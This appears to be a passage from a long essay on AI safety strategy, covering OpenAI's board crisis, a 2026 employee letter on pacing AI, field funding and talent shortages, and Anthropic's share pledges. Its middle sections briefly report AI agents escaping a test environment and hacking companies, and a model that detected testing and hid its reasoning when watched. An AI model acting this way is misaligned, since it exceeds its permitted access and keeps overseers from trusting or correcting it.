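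His reply is right, but it applies to harms as well as benefits. If RLHF would otherwise have arrived a year later, its developers gave safety researchers a year's head start and let companies use it up to a year earlier. They can't claim the whole benefit and dismiss the harm as inevitable. The work was good on balance if the head start was worth more than the days or weeks lost.

In support of this, Christiano argued that very little safety research was happening in 2018, so losing a week then did little harm. He also thought that slowing AI early would lead to faster and more sudden progress later. But he conceded that most of the follow-up research had not worked very well with GPT-3. If researchers had to wait for stronger models anyway, having the basic method early helped them less than he had hoped.

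### The removal and return of Sam Altman

On 17 November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Altman as chief executive, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. Four of the six directors supported the dismissal. Altman and his ally Greg Brockman held the other two seats, so any one of the four could have blocked it by voting against it. One of the four was Helen Toner, a former Open Philanthropy employee who had joined the board in 2021, the year Karnofsky left it.

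The four directors had much less control over what happened next. Microsoft offered jobs to Altman and anyone who followed him, and more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to accept. Ilya Sutskever, one of the four directors, also signed it. Altman was back within five days, and Toner, Sutskever and Tasha McCauley lost their board seats.

The board's stated complaint was about honesty, though many people treat the episode as a failed attempt to slow AI down. Mira Murati, then the company's chief technology officer, supported that complaint in testimony for Musk's lawsuit, saying that Altman would give two people contradictory accounts, according to Engadget's *The jury in the OpenAI case has ruled against Elon Musk*.

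In May 2024 Sutskever and Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's research on controlling much more capable AI, left the company, and OpenAI dissolved their team. The board's earlier defeat may not have caused this, because OpenAI had been growing more commercial since 2019, and Leike complained of a longer struggle over priorities and computing power. If the directors had won, much of the staff might have kept building the same systems at Microsoft. Still, the failed dismissal probably left the people most willing to challenge Altman with less influence than if they had waited, because they lost their board seats.

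A director's vote is one of the most powerful actions available to someone in AI who doesn't run a company. But when OpenAI's board voted to remove Sam Altman as CEO in November 2023, he was back in less than a week, because the company's value depended on employees who could leave.

### AI 2027

A writer can reach people in power without gaining any authority. In April 2025 the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors published *AI 2027*, a month-by-month story in which AI systems take over AI research while the United States and China race to keep up. In one of its two endings, humans go extinct. The following month, Vice-President JD Vance said he had read it.

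That is good evidence that the story got attention, but only weak evidence that it influenced policy. The administration Vance belongs to later backed attempts to stop American states from regulating AI. It may have handled AI differently in 2026 partly because officials remembered the story, but by then they had also seen AI systems break into companies, which would have alarmed even those who had never read it.

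A week after AI company employees asked for ways to slow the field, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) published a list of possible American rules in *How to pace the US frontier*. They spent most of that week on it and drew on *AI 2040: Plan A*, their earlier proposal for an international agreement. Few people could have responded so quickly, but nobody has shown that a government adopted any of the ideas because of them.

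Warnings of this kind can also attract investors. After Leopold Aschenbrenner published *Situational Awareness* (2024), an essay predicting human-level AI by 2027, he started an investment fund of the same name that buys shares in companies likely to profit from AI.

### "Pacing the Frontier"

The employees made their request in an open letter on 28 July 2026. Stan (2026), in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*, counted 1,134 signatories that day, and Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reported over 1,200 a day later. The signatories included Dario Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, as well as Schulman, who had since moved to another company.

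*Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a signed statement, said that no company or country wanted to slow down alone. It asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", but did not yet ask anyone to slow down.

The letter came a week after OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a test environment and broken into other companies, including Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Altman said the breach had forced OpenAI to pause some training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). So the breach may explain much of what happened after the letter.

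| What followed | Evidence that the letter caused it |
|---|---|
| OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the request within a day or so | Strong, because they were answering the letter |
| Lifland and colleagues published proposals on 5 August | Strong, because they were responding to its request |
| Amodei called for slower progress on 12 September | Partial, because he borrowed its phrase but gave other reasons |
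| The United States and China agreed in September to set up a hotline for AI incidents | No direct evidence |

Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that two things had changed his mind. AI had been advancing much faster since roughly that summer, mainly because it was helping to build the next generation, and the Hugging Face attack had shown what a swarm of badly behaved agents could do. He had signed the letter himself, so it can hardly have changed his mind, but it may have made his position safer to take, since he knew that senior people at rival companies agreed. That September, the lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws also urged the companies to work together, in a letter that cited recent reports of agents hacking companies (New York State Assembly, 2026).

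Some supporters of the frontier lab employees' open letter became more hopeful because of what it revealed, largely apart from its effects. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) was encouraged both by the letter's likely impact and by learning that so many people would sign it. Those people were worried before anyone asked them, so if the letter only revealed their concern, observers should be more optimistic even if it changed nothing. But showing worried people how many of their colleagues agree can also lead them to act, and Schulman gave that as a reason for signing.

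Suppose, using invented figures, that the letter raises the chance of a coordinated slowdown by one percentage point, and that a slowdown would lower existential risk by two points. The letter then averts 200 microdooms, or about 0.17 for each of its 1,200 signatories. The last person to sign added less than that, because a letter with 1,199 names would have worked just as well. The organisers and the first chief scientist to agree may have added far more. Signing took very little time, though, so even a hundredth of a microdoom would compare well with most other uses of that time.

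Nate Soares of MIRI thought the organisers had played down the danger to get signatures. They wrote that a good outcome "is not guaranteed", when many experts put the chance of civilisation's destruction at anywhere from 2 to over 90 per cent. Mowshowitz agreed that the wording was vague but thought this was deliberate and worth it, because it let people with different views of the risk sign. The organisers also had a practical reason to address the government, since competitors who agree among themselves to slow down may break American antitrust law, as the law firm Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* explains.

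### Whether safety-minded staff lower the risk or hasten it

About 9.8 per cent of Anthropic's employees had signed the warning on the first evening, compared with 3.3 per cent at OpenAI and 1.9 per cent at Google DeepMind, according to a count of names that Mowshowitz quoted. Supporters of working inside AI companies could cite these signatures as a benefit of doing so, because a warning from the people who build AI is hard to dismiss. But the signatures are weaker evidence than they look, since signing is easy when the chief executive has signed too.

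Amodei argues that Anthropic starts a "Race to the Top". When recruits choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. After a few have done so, he says, those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. In September 2026 Anthropic promised to give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, and OpenAI soon promised the same. In November Anthropic postponed the main training of its next flagship model by at least six weeks and moved more than 100 people from making models more capable to alignment and security, according to La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo*.

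Each of these examples has limits. Mowshowitz found in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that evaluators had received less access than employees have, partly because the companies wanted to protect trade secrets. A delay by one company also slows the field by no more than that company's lead. If Anthropic's closest rival is three weeks behind, the rival will catch up halfway through a six-week delay. Amodei thought an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, but six weeks is only about a ninth of a year.

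Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon earlier in 2026 also had mixed results. The company refused to let the military use its models for domestic mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon declared it a "supply chain risk". The refusal inspired people at other companies. Nearly a thousand employees of Google and OpenAI signed a letter urging their own companies to resist similar pressure, according to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*. But both companies were reportedly negotiating to accept the arrangement Anthropic had rejected, so the Pentagon may still have gotten what it wanted.

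Critics reply that Anthropic also starts the other kind of race. Amodei concedes that a safety-minded company has more influence when it leads, and that leading accelerates the field. Mowshowitz thinks the influence doesn't justify the acceleration, because he considers even Anthropic's standards far too low. Karpf's *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race Amodei warned about and preparing to sell shares to the public. Karpf didn't want the industry to police itself, however sincere its leaders were. Observer's *Dario Amodei Wants to Pace A.I* (2026) reported concern in China that the American calls to slow down were a coordinated attempt to stop the country from catching up.

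Critics can also point to OpenAI's handling of GPT-6 Astra, where safety staff found a problem but didn't have enough influence to stop the release. The company paused its largest training run for a few weeks to improve security, which was expensive. But Astra detected about half the time that it was being tested, and it wrote down less of its reasoning when told that people were reading it. Rodriguez (2026), in *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own*, says the testers told OpenAI that they couldn't tell whether Astra was safe, and that OpenAI released it anyway.

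Karnofsky, who now works at Anthropic, has argued for measures that help companies reduce risk without slowing them down. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* notes that critics see this as motivated reasoning. They may be right about the motive, but competing companies are more likely to adopt these measures than ones that slow them down. Such measures don't help, though, if the only way to avoid a catastrophe is to stop AI development.

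Much of this dispute concerns whole companies, and an ordinary employee has a far smaller effect in either direction. Suppose, to use an invented figure, that reaching dangerous AI one year later would lower existential risk by five percentage points. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have about 26,000 employees in total. If all of them did nothing but speed AI up, and nobody else contributed, each would bring it forward by about 20 minutes for every year of work, adding about 1.9 microdooms. A safety engineer whose work is a tenth as useful for building stronger models would add about 0.2. That is much less than the 16 microdooms that one more person in the field would avert in Jurkovic's updated model, though that estimate depends on safety work being helpful.

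The few people who start a company or invent something the whole industry adopts may do much more harm. On the same assumption, someone who brings dangerous AI forward by three days adds about 400 microdooms. Christiano thought losing a few days in 2018 had done far less harm than that, because hardly anyone would have used them for safety research. With an equally useful invention in 2026, safety research would lose those days at a time when it has many more researchers and, in Amodei's view, models that are finally capable enough to be worth studying.

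## Whether money or people have been scarcer, 2000 to 2026

The usual advice about whether to work on AI safety or fund it has followed the supply of money. When the Singularity Institute operated on a few hundred thousand dollars a year, it told most of its supporters to donate. After a large foundation began funding the field, 80,000 Hours started telling readers to look for jobs that nobody suitable was filling. By 2026 the largest funder expected to give away about $1 billion in a year for work on AI, but could not find enough people to decide where the money should go.

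*An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* gives estimates for 2017, 2019 and 2023, which the table lists with figures for other years. The rows don't all cover the same things, so only the large differences are very informative.

| Year | Spending in the year | People |
|---|---|---|
| 2011 | About $0.5 million (Singularity Institute alone) | 4 full-time employees, plus a few fellows |
| 2017 | About $9 million (whole field) | — |
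| 2019 | About $40 million (effective altruist funding) | — |
| 2023 | About $80 million (three main funds), plus perhaps $32 million at companies | About 350 |
| 2025 | More than $140 million (Coefficient Giving's technical grants alone) | About 1,100 |
| 2026 | About $1 billion expected (Coefficient Giving's AI grants alone) | Perhaps a few thousand |

Jurkovic assumed the figure of 350 people in his model, and the 1,100 comes from the 2025 count of the field. The last headcount is a rough guess by people who run training programmes, and it probably includes many researchers the stricter count left out. The $32 million for companies is an estimate of what four of them spent on their safety teams. It is the likely size of each team times a typical salary, roughly doubled to cover offices, computing and other costs.

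Between 2023 and 2026, Coefficient Giving's yearly spending in this area rose about 22-fold, from about $46 million to an expected $1 billion. Some of that growth comes from a broader definition, because the $46 million covers only work on the risks from very advanced AI. But even if half of the $1 billion fell outside the narrower definition, spending would have grown about elevenfold. Over roughly the same period, the number of people grew about threefold by the strict count and perhaps tenfold by the loose one.

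### What the Singularity Institute could have done with more

In early 2011 Karnofsky interviewed Singularity Institute staff for GiveWell. They told him the Institute spent about $500,000 a year. Yudkowsky earned about $80,000, and the other three full-time employees earned between $36,000 and $60,000. Research fellows got a room, meals and in some cases $1,500 a month. The Institute had received $500,000 to $700,000 over the previous year. Peter Thiel gave $250,000 of that, between a third and a half of the total.

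Karnofsky asked whether much more money would lead to much more activity. The staff said they had no immediate plans for it, though they wanted a small surplus in case they met someone they wanted to hire, and they were considering better premises. They said an attempt to build a Friendly AI might one day cost several million dollars a year, but they first needed the theoretical groundwork and the right team.

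That same winter, the Institute had been asking the public for up to $125,000 in matched donations. The two positions are compatible because donations paid the salaries, and a new donor would have mattered a great deal if Thiel had stopped giving. But an extra million dollars would mostly have sat in the bank until the Institute found researchers to hire. The field had little money, but it could not have grown quickly even with plenty.

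### The turn to talent gaps

In 2015 Elon Musk gave $10 million to the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from AI and other technologies. That gift was larger than the whole field's estimated spending in 2017. Open Philanthropy, backed by a Facebook co-founder's fortune, was becoming a much bigger source of money.

About then, 80,000 Hours began to emphasise "talent gaps", meaning useful work that goes undone because nobody suitable is available. A large foundation was ready to pay for good projects, so another capable researcher seemed likely to add more than another donor.

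Estimates of spending from these years are rough. Toby Ord put spending on AI risk in 2020 at between $10 million and $50 million. The $9 million estimate for 2017 presumably leaves out Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI, which came to $10 million a year. Still, the $40 million estimated for 2019 was about 80 times what the Singularity Institute had spent in 2011, so it made sense to reconsider advice from around 2011.

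#### Putting a price on a recent hire

Surveys between 2017 and 2019 seemed to support the new advice. In the one described earlier, organisations put very high prices on losing a recent hire for three years. People soon disagreed about what the answers meant. If employees were worth so much more than they cost, it was odd that these organisations rejected so many applicants.

Part of the explanation is that the question concerned people already in the job, not the next applicant. It also assumed that the lost employee would do no work for anyone else, which raises the price because the whole field loses that person. In practice, someone who declines a job usually does something else useful, or donates.

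The answers also depend on how rich the organisation is. Suppose two charities employ equally good engineers. One will have to dismiss staff unless it raises $300,000, so it would give up its engineer for that amount. The other has three years' spending in the bank and two posts it cannot fill, so it might refuse $2 million. The richer charity names a much higher price because it has less use for extra money.

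The surveys are therefore some evidence that extra donations had become less useful to well-funded organisations. But the organisations didn't have to act on their answers, so guessing carelessly had no consequences for them.

### From surplus to bankruptcy

In 2021 people who had made fortunes in cryptocurrency gave away very large amounts. An anonymous donor gave MIRI $15.6 million, and Vitalik Buterin, a founder of Ethereum, gave it $4 million. The Future of Life Institute received cryptocurrency worth $665 million, more than effective altruists would have spent on AI safety in 16 years at their 2019 rate.

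The Future Fund followed in February 2022. Its money came from FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange run by Sam Bankman-Fried, who was then the best-known person earning to give. By August it had awarded about $32 million in grants to AI safety projects, although it may not have paid them all in full. At that rate it would have awarded about $64 million in a year, more than Open Philanthropy spent on AI safety in 2023.

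With so much money available, people worried about who was asking for it. *The funding conversation we left unfinished* quotes a post from April 2022 in which applicants boast that they only had to pretend to care about a cause to get a grant. One programme was offering $50,000 scholarships with no conditions. If easy money attracts people who are good at pretending, funders must spend more time checking each application, so a surplus of money makes good grantmakers more valuable.

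FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November 2022 and the Future Fund closed. A commenter on *The funding conversation we left unfinished* estimated that the fund had awarded $150 million to $200 million across all causes, and noted that several of the largest awards went to bioscience companies with no clear connection to effective altruism. Recipients had to return many of the grants made after 11 August. Other recipients returned money voluntarily or as part of a settlement. A court later sentenced Bankman-Fried to 25 years in prison for fraud.

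The collapse of FTX harmed people who had done nothing wrong. A researcher who had left a job because of a Future Fund grant could lose that income and have to repay what they had already received. An organisation with several donors could survive more easily than one that had planned its growth around FTX.

In 2023 most philanthropic money for AI safety came from three funds. Open Philanthropy gave about $46 million, the Survival and Flourishing Fund (financed mainly by Jaan Tallinn) gave about $30 million, and the Long-Term Future Fund gave about $4.3 million. Small applicants depended heavily on the Long-Term Future Fund, whose median AI safety grant was $25,000, compared with $257,000 at Open Philanthropy.

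Money was scarcer after FTX collapsed, so ordinary donors had a better reason to give, but they supplied only a small part of the total. The more than 8,000 members Giving What We Can had at the time gave an estimated total of about $1 million a year to AI safety, according to the funding overview. Even in 2023, the Long-Term Future Fund also lacked people. One of its managers described how hard it was to review applications with a small staff that kept changing.

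### The shortage of grantmakers

By 2026 Coefficient Giving saw a shortage of staff as the main limit on what it could fund. In May it expected to make about $1 billion in AI grants that year from the fortune of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, and it was also advising dozens of other donors. It estimated that a new grantmaker would direct more than $30 million in their first year, and possibly more than $100 million. It had extended a job application deadline because too few people had applied, and it often hired fewer people in a round than it had planned.

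These numbers are consistent with how few grantmakers there are. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026), a review of what organisations have published about hiring, reports that only 30 to 60 people in the world work as AI safety grantmakers. If they split the $1 billion equally, each would handle $17 million to $33 million. Coefficient Giving's three-person technical team handled more than $140 million of grants in 2025, or about $47 million per person.

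Part of the reason is that the work has changed. Reading applications takes relatively little time, but Coefficient Giving now spends more effort deciding what the field lacks, finding someone who could start an organisation to supply it, and persuading them to do so. It wanted dozens of new projects, including a credible scorecard for AI companies and more specialist auditors. It had closed one of its open calls for applications to free up staff for this work.

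#### Scott Alexander's objection

The blogger Scott Alexander doubted that money had to go unspent because there were too few grantmakers. He named five organisations, including METR and MATS, that he thought could each make good use of another $10 million. He had worked as a temporary grantmaker for the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which brings people in for a month or two and gives out millions of dollars on fairly simple judgements. He argued that if this approach works, Coefficient Giving could use it too, and if it doesn't, the Survival and Flourishing Fund should stop using it.

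Coefficient Giving replied that an organisation it likes can still be short of money for several reasons:

- The organisation wants a variety of funders, and money from anyone else is harder to find than money from Coefficient Giving.
- It could do some good with more money, but less than Coefficient Giving expects from its other grants.
- It has only recently become able to spend more, and Coefficient Giving can't review every grantee every few months.
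- It is waiting in a queue for a review that nobody has had time to do.

Alexander might also have missed a large grant that Coefficient Giving had already approved. Another commenter pointed out that Coefficient Giving had funded almost all of his five examples, most of them within the past year.

Only the last two reasons on the list support the claim that staff are scarce. An organisation that falls below Coefficient Giving's standard would still fall below it if the foundation hired ten more grantmakers. The wish for a variety of funders favours small donors, because $10,000 from an engineer may be more useful to METR than $10,000 from the foundation that already provides much of the field's funding. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* says that Coefficient Giving provides probably well over half of philanthropic money for AI safety, and that there are whole groups of projects it doesn't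 fund.

The $30 million in Coefficient Giving's estimate may not all be additional, because Coefficient Giving said that without the extra grantmaker the money would usually wait in an account for another year. If that is right, and a dollar does 20 per cent more good now than next year, granting the $30 million one year earlier is worth about as much as an extra $6 million. If instead the backlog keeps growing until it is too late to use the money, the whole $30 million is additional. Even $6 million is 40 times what the software engineer in the earlier examples could donate in a year, so grantmaking looks much better than earning to give for someone who could get the job and do it well.

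Few people can be sure they are in that position. Alexander quoted a grantmaker's earlier statement that candidates needed about six years of relevant experience. Coefficient Giving answered that some of its posts suit people straight from university, and named four people who had moved large sums within 18 months. Somebody then pointed out that all four had gone to Harvard or Oxford. A bad grantmaker can also do large-scale harm, and one critic cited the 2017 grant to OpenAI as a reason for caution.

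#### Paying for results

Donors can avoid some of this work by offering a prize. The Ansari XPRIZE promised $10 million to the first private team to fly a reusable crewed craft to space twice within two weeks. By 2004, 26 teams had spent more than $100 million trying to win it, and nobody had needed to judge their plans in advance. In 2007 five governments and the Gates Foundation took a similar approach when they committed $1.5 billion to top up the price of any pneumococcal vaccine that met their standards. Three products had qualified by 2020.

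Prizes would suit some parts of AI safety, such as independently reproducing a published result or building a monitoring tool that passes a fixed test. But a judge has to be able to recognise success, and nobody knows how to write a test that proves an AI system is safe when it is much more capable than its testers. Teams also need money before they win, so prizes tend to favour people who already have backers.

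### Many beginners and few people to supervise them

The field has many people who want to enter it but too few who can lead, and the shortage of grantmakers is one example.

*Talent Constraints in AI Safety* forecasts that 2,000 to 2,500 people will complete research fellowships in 2026, about twice the number counted in the whole field a year earlier. MATS reports that 80 per cent of the people who took part before 2025 went on to work in AI safety, and a tenth founded an organisation. If 80 per cent of the 2026 fellows also stayed, 1,600 to 2,000 people would be looking for places in the field. But MATS is one of the most prestigious programmes, so the average share across all programmes is probably lower.

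MATS Research, which runs that fellowship, interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leaders and funders in the last three months of 2025. They described a shortage of senior researchers. Each one can supervise only a few beginners before the quality suffers, so even organisations with money hire slowly and look for people who need hardly any guidance. These organisations also prefer candidates whom a trusted colleague has already worked with, because a bad hire would use up supervision they can't spare.

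AI may be making this worse for beginners. The managers found that experienced engineers get far more out of AI tools than junior ones, who often accept bad code that somebody has to rewrite. They expected to need fewer junior people for technical work within two to five years, but more people who can choose research questions, manage projects or explain technical results to governments.

MATS Research calls its report a summary of impressions, not a statistical study, and it heard from fewer people in governance than in technical research. It also hadn't formally checked whether the predictions in its previous report, from 2024, had come true. What the managers said about their current difficulties is probably more reliable than their forecasts for 2030.

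#### Managers, operators and founders

The shortage extends beyond research. Organisations that advertise a post in operations or programme management may get hundreds of applications, but sometimes five or fewer applicants meet the basic requirements. Training programmes do little to help, since about 20 fellowships prepare people for research and only about seven prepare them for other roles. Those seven were expected to train around 300 people in 2026.

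One good head of operations can let an organisation hire several more researchers. In Christiano's terms, that person produces much more than the salary buys. But *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* finds that employers often have to choose between experienced managers who don't care much about the cause and committed beginners who have never managed anyone. People who understand both AI and how governments work are also hard to find, as are computer security experts, whose skills appeared in nearly half of the jobs at AI companies on 80,000 Hours' list.

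The review found no solid evidence for the frequent complaint that the field has too few founders, though it did find stories of organisations that had searched a long time for a leader. Its author guesses that a few dozen AI safety organisations start each year and that perhaps only a handful turn out to matter. There may be enough potential founders but too little help for them. The author had been in the field for only four months and relied heavily on posts by MATS, which trains people, and Coefficient Giving, which was recruiting, so both had reasons to describe a shortage.

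Some of these shortages may come from where employers look for staff. The review claimed that almost no group outside AI safety had experience building a field. A reader objected that the environmental movement has done this for over a century, and that labour, religious and health movements employ thousands of people with the same skills. An organiser from one of these movements would need months to learn about AI, which is less than the years it takes to learn to run a national campaign.

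More money might ease other shortages. Leading an AI safety organisation carries more risk than working as a researcher, often for little extra pay or status. If a charity can't find a director at $150,000, there may still be suitable people who would take the job for more. A donor may be able to fill the post by funding a higher salary or guaranteeing it for three years. This won't work for skills that very few people have, such as the judgement of a researcher who has led several successful projects.

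### Anthropic's listing

Much more money may be coming. Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026 at an issue price of $83, which valued the company at about $1.5 trillion. Under four promises, part of that value would go to charity or other public purposes.

Its seven founders have pledged to donate 80 per cent of their shares. An Associated Press report carried by KSL valued the pledge at $112 billion at the issue price, which implies that the founders own about $20 billion of shares each. They can revoke the pledge, so charities cannot treat it as a debt.

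The company has also set aside 5 per cent of its shares for an Anthropic Public Benefit Fund, which it will own. The fund may donate to charities or give money directly to groups of people, such as workers whose jobs AI has changed. It can't use the shares to pay for lobbying or political donations, according to The News International's *Anthropic pledges 5% of shares to new public benefit fund*. Its announced purposes are much broader than AI safety, and its first commitment was $200 million to study how AI affects workers.

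Staff have also made pledges. Business Standard's *Anthropic commits 5% of its stock to new 'public benefit' fund* (2026) reported that about half of employees have joined a programme in which Anthropic adds to the shares they give. It adds three shares for each one given by longer-serving staff and one for each one given by newer staff. UA.News' *Anthropic’s IPO could direct up to $156 billion to charity* relays an estimate that staff had pledged about $23 billion and that the company would add about $53 billion. That is an average of 2.3 shares added for each share given, so about two-thirds of the pledged value must come from staff who get the three-for-one match.

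Anthropic's October filing lists the fund's 5 per cent and a reserve of more than 550 million shares for the company's matching gifts. It left the share price blank, according to Kahawatungu's *Anthropic S-1 IPO Filing* (2026), so any dollar value depends on the market. The shares closed on the first day at about $97, 17.1 per cent above the issue price. By 27 November they had fallen as low as $73, according to onvista's *Anthropic* (2026).

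| Source | Value at $83 a share | Value at $73 a share |
|---|---|---|
| Founders' pledge | $112 billion | $99 billion |
| Public Benefit Fund | $71 billion | $62 billion |
| Company's matching gifts | $46 billion | $40 billion |
| Staff pledges | $20 billion | $18 billion |
| Total | $249 billion | $219 billion |

The last three rows convert the published estimates, which assumed a price of about $95. The total is about 17 per cent of the company, close to the roughly 20 per cent of its shares that Anthropic has said would go to the public good. A $10 fall in the share price removes about $30 billion, 30 times what Coefficient Giving expected to spend on AI in 2026.

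#### When the money can move

Little of this can reach charities before spring 2027. Employees could sell 10 per cent of their shares on the first day and may sell another 35 per cent after the first quarterly results, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s $81 billion IPO creates a massive payday*. For later sales, most must fix the number of shares, the price and the date in advance, and many must then wait 60 days before selling. KSL reports that many employees can't give away the bulk of their shares until spring either.

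The founders have to wait longer. According to Financial Express' *Anthropic Stock Lock-Up Expiry*, they can transfer up to 29 per cent of their holdings after the results for the first quarter of 2027 or 180 days after the prospectus (mid-May), whichever comes first. At the issue price, 29 per cent is about $40 billion. They may have to keep the rest until November 2027. They could give the shares away and still keep control of the company, because a separate share carries 50.1 per cent of the votes.

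Even if employees give away billions of dollars in 2027, the money could sit for years before anyone chooses a project to fund. Many employees will probably use donor-advised funds, accounts from which the donor recommends gifts to charities. The donor gets the tax deduction on paying in and can't take the money back, but American law sets no deadline for the money to reach a charity.

Nobody knows how much will go to AI safety. The philosopher Peter Singer told the Associated Press that the new wealth was a "once-in-a-lifetime kind of opportunity" to reduce extreme poverty, and animal welfare groups also hope for a share. If the staff pledges and the company's matching gifts keep their value at $73, donors spread them over ten years, and a tenth goes to AI safety, the field would receive about $580 million a year, more than half as much as Coefficient Giving's AI grants in 2026. If only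 1 per cent goes to AI safety, it would receive $58 million a year.

The comparison with FTX is only partly right. Transformer quotes Jeff Kaufman's point that nobody could reclaim gifts of legitimately earned shares, even if Anthropic later failed. A charity that had already received and sold its shares would therefore be safe, but one that had only hired staff in the expectation of receiving them would be in much the same trouble as one that had counted on the Future Fund. The largest existing funder isn't fully independent of Anthropic either, since Moskovitz was an early investor. He and Tuna have moved their stake into a nonprofit so that they don't personally profit from it.

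#### The OpenAI Foundation

OpenAI's foundation held even more, with about 26 per cent of the company, a stake worth roughly $220 billion at the March 2026 valuation, according to AI Coachella Valley (2026). When OpenAI reorganised in October 2025, the foundation committed $25 billion to medical research and to making society more resilient to AI.

Only part of that will pay for AI safety as this field defines it, and a commitment of $25 billion is a poor guide to how much the foundation will spend in a given year. But if it gave away 1 per cent of its stake each year, that would be $2.2 billion, more than twice Coefficient Giving's AI grants. It would also need grantmakers, and it would be recruiting them from the same few dozen people.

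### Donors who became rich through direct work

Most of Anthropic's new donors did not take their jobs to donate. In 2021 the company was raising money to make AI systems safer and easier to understand, and in April 2022 it had a team of around 40, according to Financial Express' *From AI safety startup to Wall Street* (2026). Someone who joined then to work on AI safety may now be able to donate more than almost anyone who went into banking to fund that work.

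Anthropic has about 5,300 employees. If half of them made the staff pledges, the average pledge at $73 a share is about $6.7 million, and the company's matching gifts add about $15 million. The software engineer who donates $150,000 a year would need about 45 years to give $6.7 million. Individual pledges vary widely, since an employee who joined in 2022 owns far more stock than one who joined last summer.

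This comparison picks out the most successful company after the fact, so it doesn't show that direct work is generally the best way to get rich for charity. People who joined MIRI or METR in the same years were also doing direct work, but those nonprofits have no shares to give them. Someone who joined FTX in early 2022 to earn and donate might have looked wiser at the time than someone who joined Anthropic. Critics would add that much of the work at Anthropic has been building more powerful AI, and that donating the proceeds doesn't undo any harm this causes.

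New employees also can't expect the same growth. At $73 a share, Anthropic is worth about $1.3 trillion, so a twentyfold rise would make it worth about $26 trillion. New staff get one matching share for each share they donate, while early staff get three. A person who joins in 2027 mainly to donate will be choosing a well-paid job with some risk, much like the engineer's other offers.

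## When to work and when to give

The best time to give may come well before the work matters most, because useful work takes preparation. A researcher needs years of practice before leading a project, and a new organisation needs time to hire people, find out what works and earn officials' trust. If powerful AI is three years away, a gift in the third year can't buy an organisation with three years' experience. An engineer who saves $150,000 this year can donate it next year, with interest, but can't save hours of work in the same way. This may be a reason to work now and give later, but giving later also leaves less time for preparation.

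### Early work and late work

Ord's *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014) gives one reason to delay work and four reasons to do it early. The reason to wait is that people are "nearsighted" about distant threats. Someone might spend ten years trying to make self-improving AI safe, then learn that a different risk mattered more, that policy would have helped more than research, or that ordinary AI researchers would have solved the problem anyway. Ten years of work done closer to the danger would be better targeted.

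His reasons to start early were:

- Course setting. If a whole field is heading in the wrong direction, correcting it sooner wastes less effort.
- Self-improvement. A skill, a political connection or a better-run organisation pays off over all the years that follow.
- Growth. Ord thought that an hour spent recruiting people early on could well produce a hundred extra hours of work later.
- Serial depth. Some research has many steps that people must complete in order, so extra staff at the end can't make up for a late start. Ord was least certain of this reason, because the examples he knew from business covered a couple of years at most.

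A survey of 174 experts had recently given a median date of 2040 for an even chance of roughly human-level AI, so Ord expected most of the risk from AI to lie 25 to 35 years away. He thought research on a specific problem that early might have less than a tenth of its later value, while work on growth or direction might have ten times its later value. The best career advice would then change over the decades, from building a movement, to accumulating flexible resources such as money, to specialist technical work. He made an exception for early research that helps people choose a direction, wins academic respect or keeps supporters interested.

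The value of growing the field depends heavily on how much time is left. Suppose the software engineer from the earlier examples can spend this year either on safety work or on recruiting two people who would otherwise never have entered the field. The recruits train for two years and are then as productive as the engineer. If 15 years remain, recruiting produces 24 years of work instead of one. If five years remain, it produces four. If three remain, it produces nothing, because the recruits finish training just as time runs out.

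Developments since 2014 partly support Ord's caution about early research. Muehlhauser's 2011 list of technical problems, for example, is now badly out of date. But by 2022 OpenAI was using learning from human feedback, which Christiano helped develop, in ChatGPT. That work mattered well before the 2030s, whether or not it reduced the risk.

For anyone who expects powerful AI within a few years, Ord's reasoning now favours direct work, since the threat is much easier to see and growth has less time to produce results. But Ord doesn't think anyone should be confident about when it will arrive, and he argues in *Broad Timelines* that this uncertainty matters even more for how a community divides its work than for one person's plans. A field of a thousand people can have some prepare for 2028 and others for 2040, while one person can't train for a decade and also be ready next year.

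### A model of how fast to spend

Cook and Corlouer (2022), in *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, built a mathematical model of the same problem for money. They imagined one funder who controls everything that effective altruists have set aside for AI risk. Each year the funder spends some of it on research and some on gaining influence over AI developers, and the rest earns a return. In its simplest form, the model has three parts:

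- The fund grows by r × M − x in a year, where M is its size, r is the rate of return and x is the year's spending.
- The stock of research grows by x^0.3, so doubling a year's spending produces only 1.23 times as much new research.
- The chance that AI goes well when it arrives is 1/(1 + e^(−l(S − S₀))). S measures how well prepared people are, S₀ is the level of preparation that gives an even chance, and l controls how steeply the chance rises around that level.

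A program then searches for the spending schedule that gives the best chance of success, averaged over the dates on which AI might arrive. Waiting lets the fund earn more returns, but because of the exponent of 0.3, a last-minute rush produces less research for the same money. Spending $100 million in one year produces a fifth as much research as spending $10 million a year for ten years.

In Cook and Corlouer's model, the fund starts with $4 billion. They assumed that it would grow by 20 per cent a year at first and by 8.5 per cent eventually, and that influence over AI developers would lose half its value every 2.8 years. The table shows the model's average yearly spending from the fund between 2022 and 2030.

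| Difficulty of making AI safe | AI expected around 2030 | AI expected around 2040 | AI expected around 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 25% | 18% | 15% |
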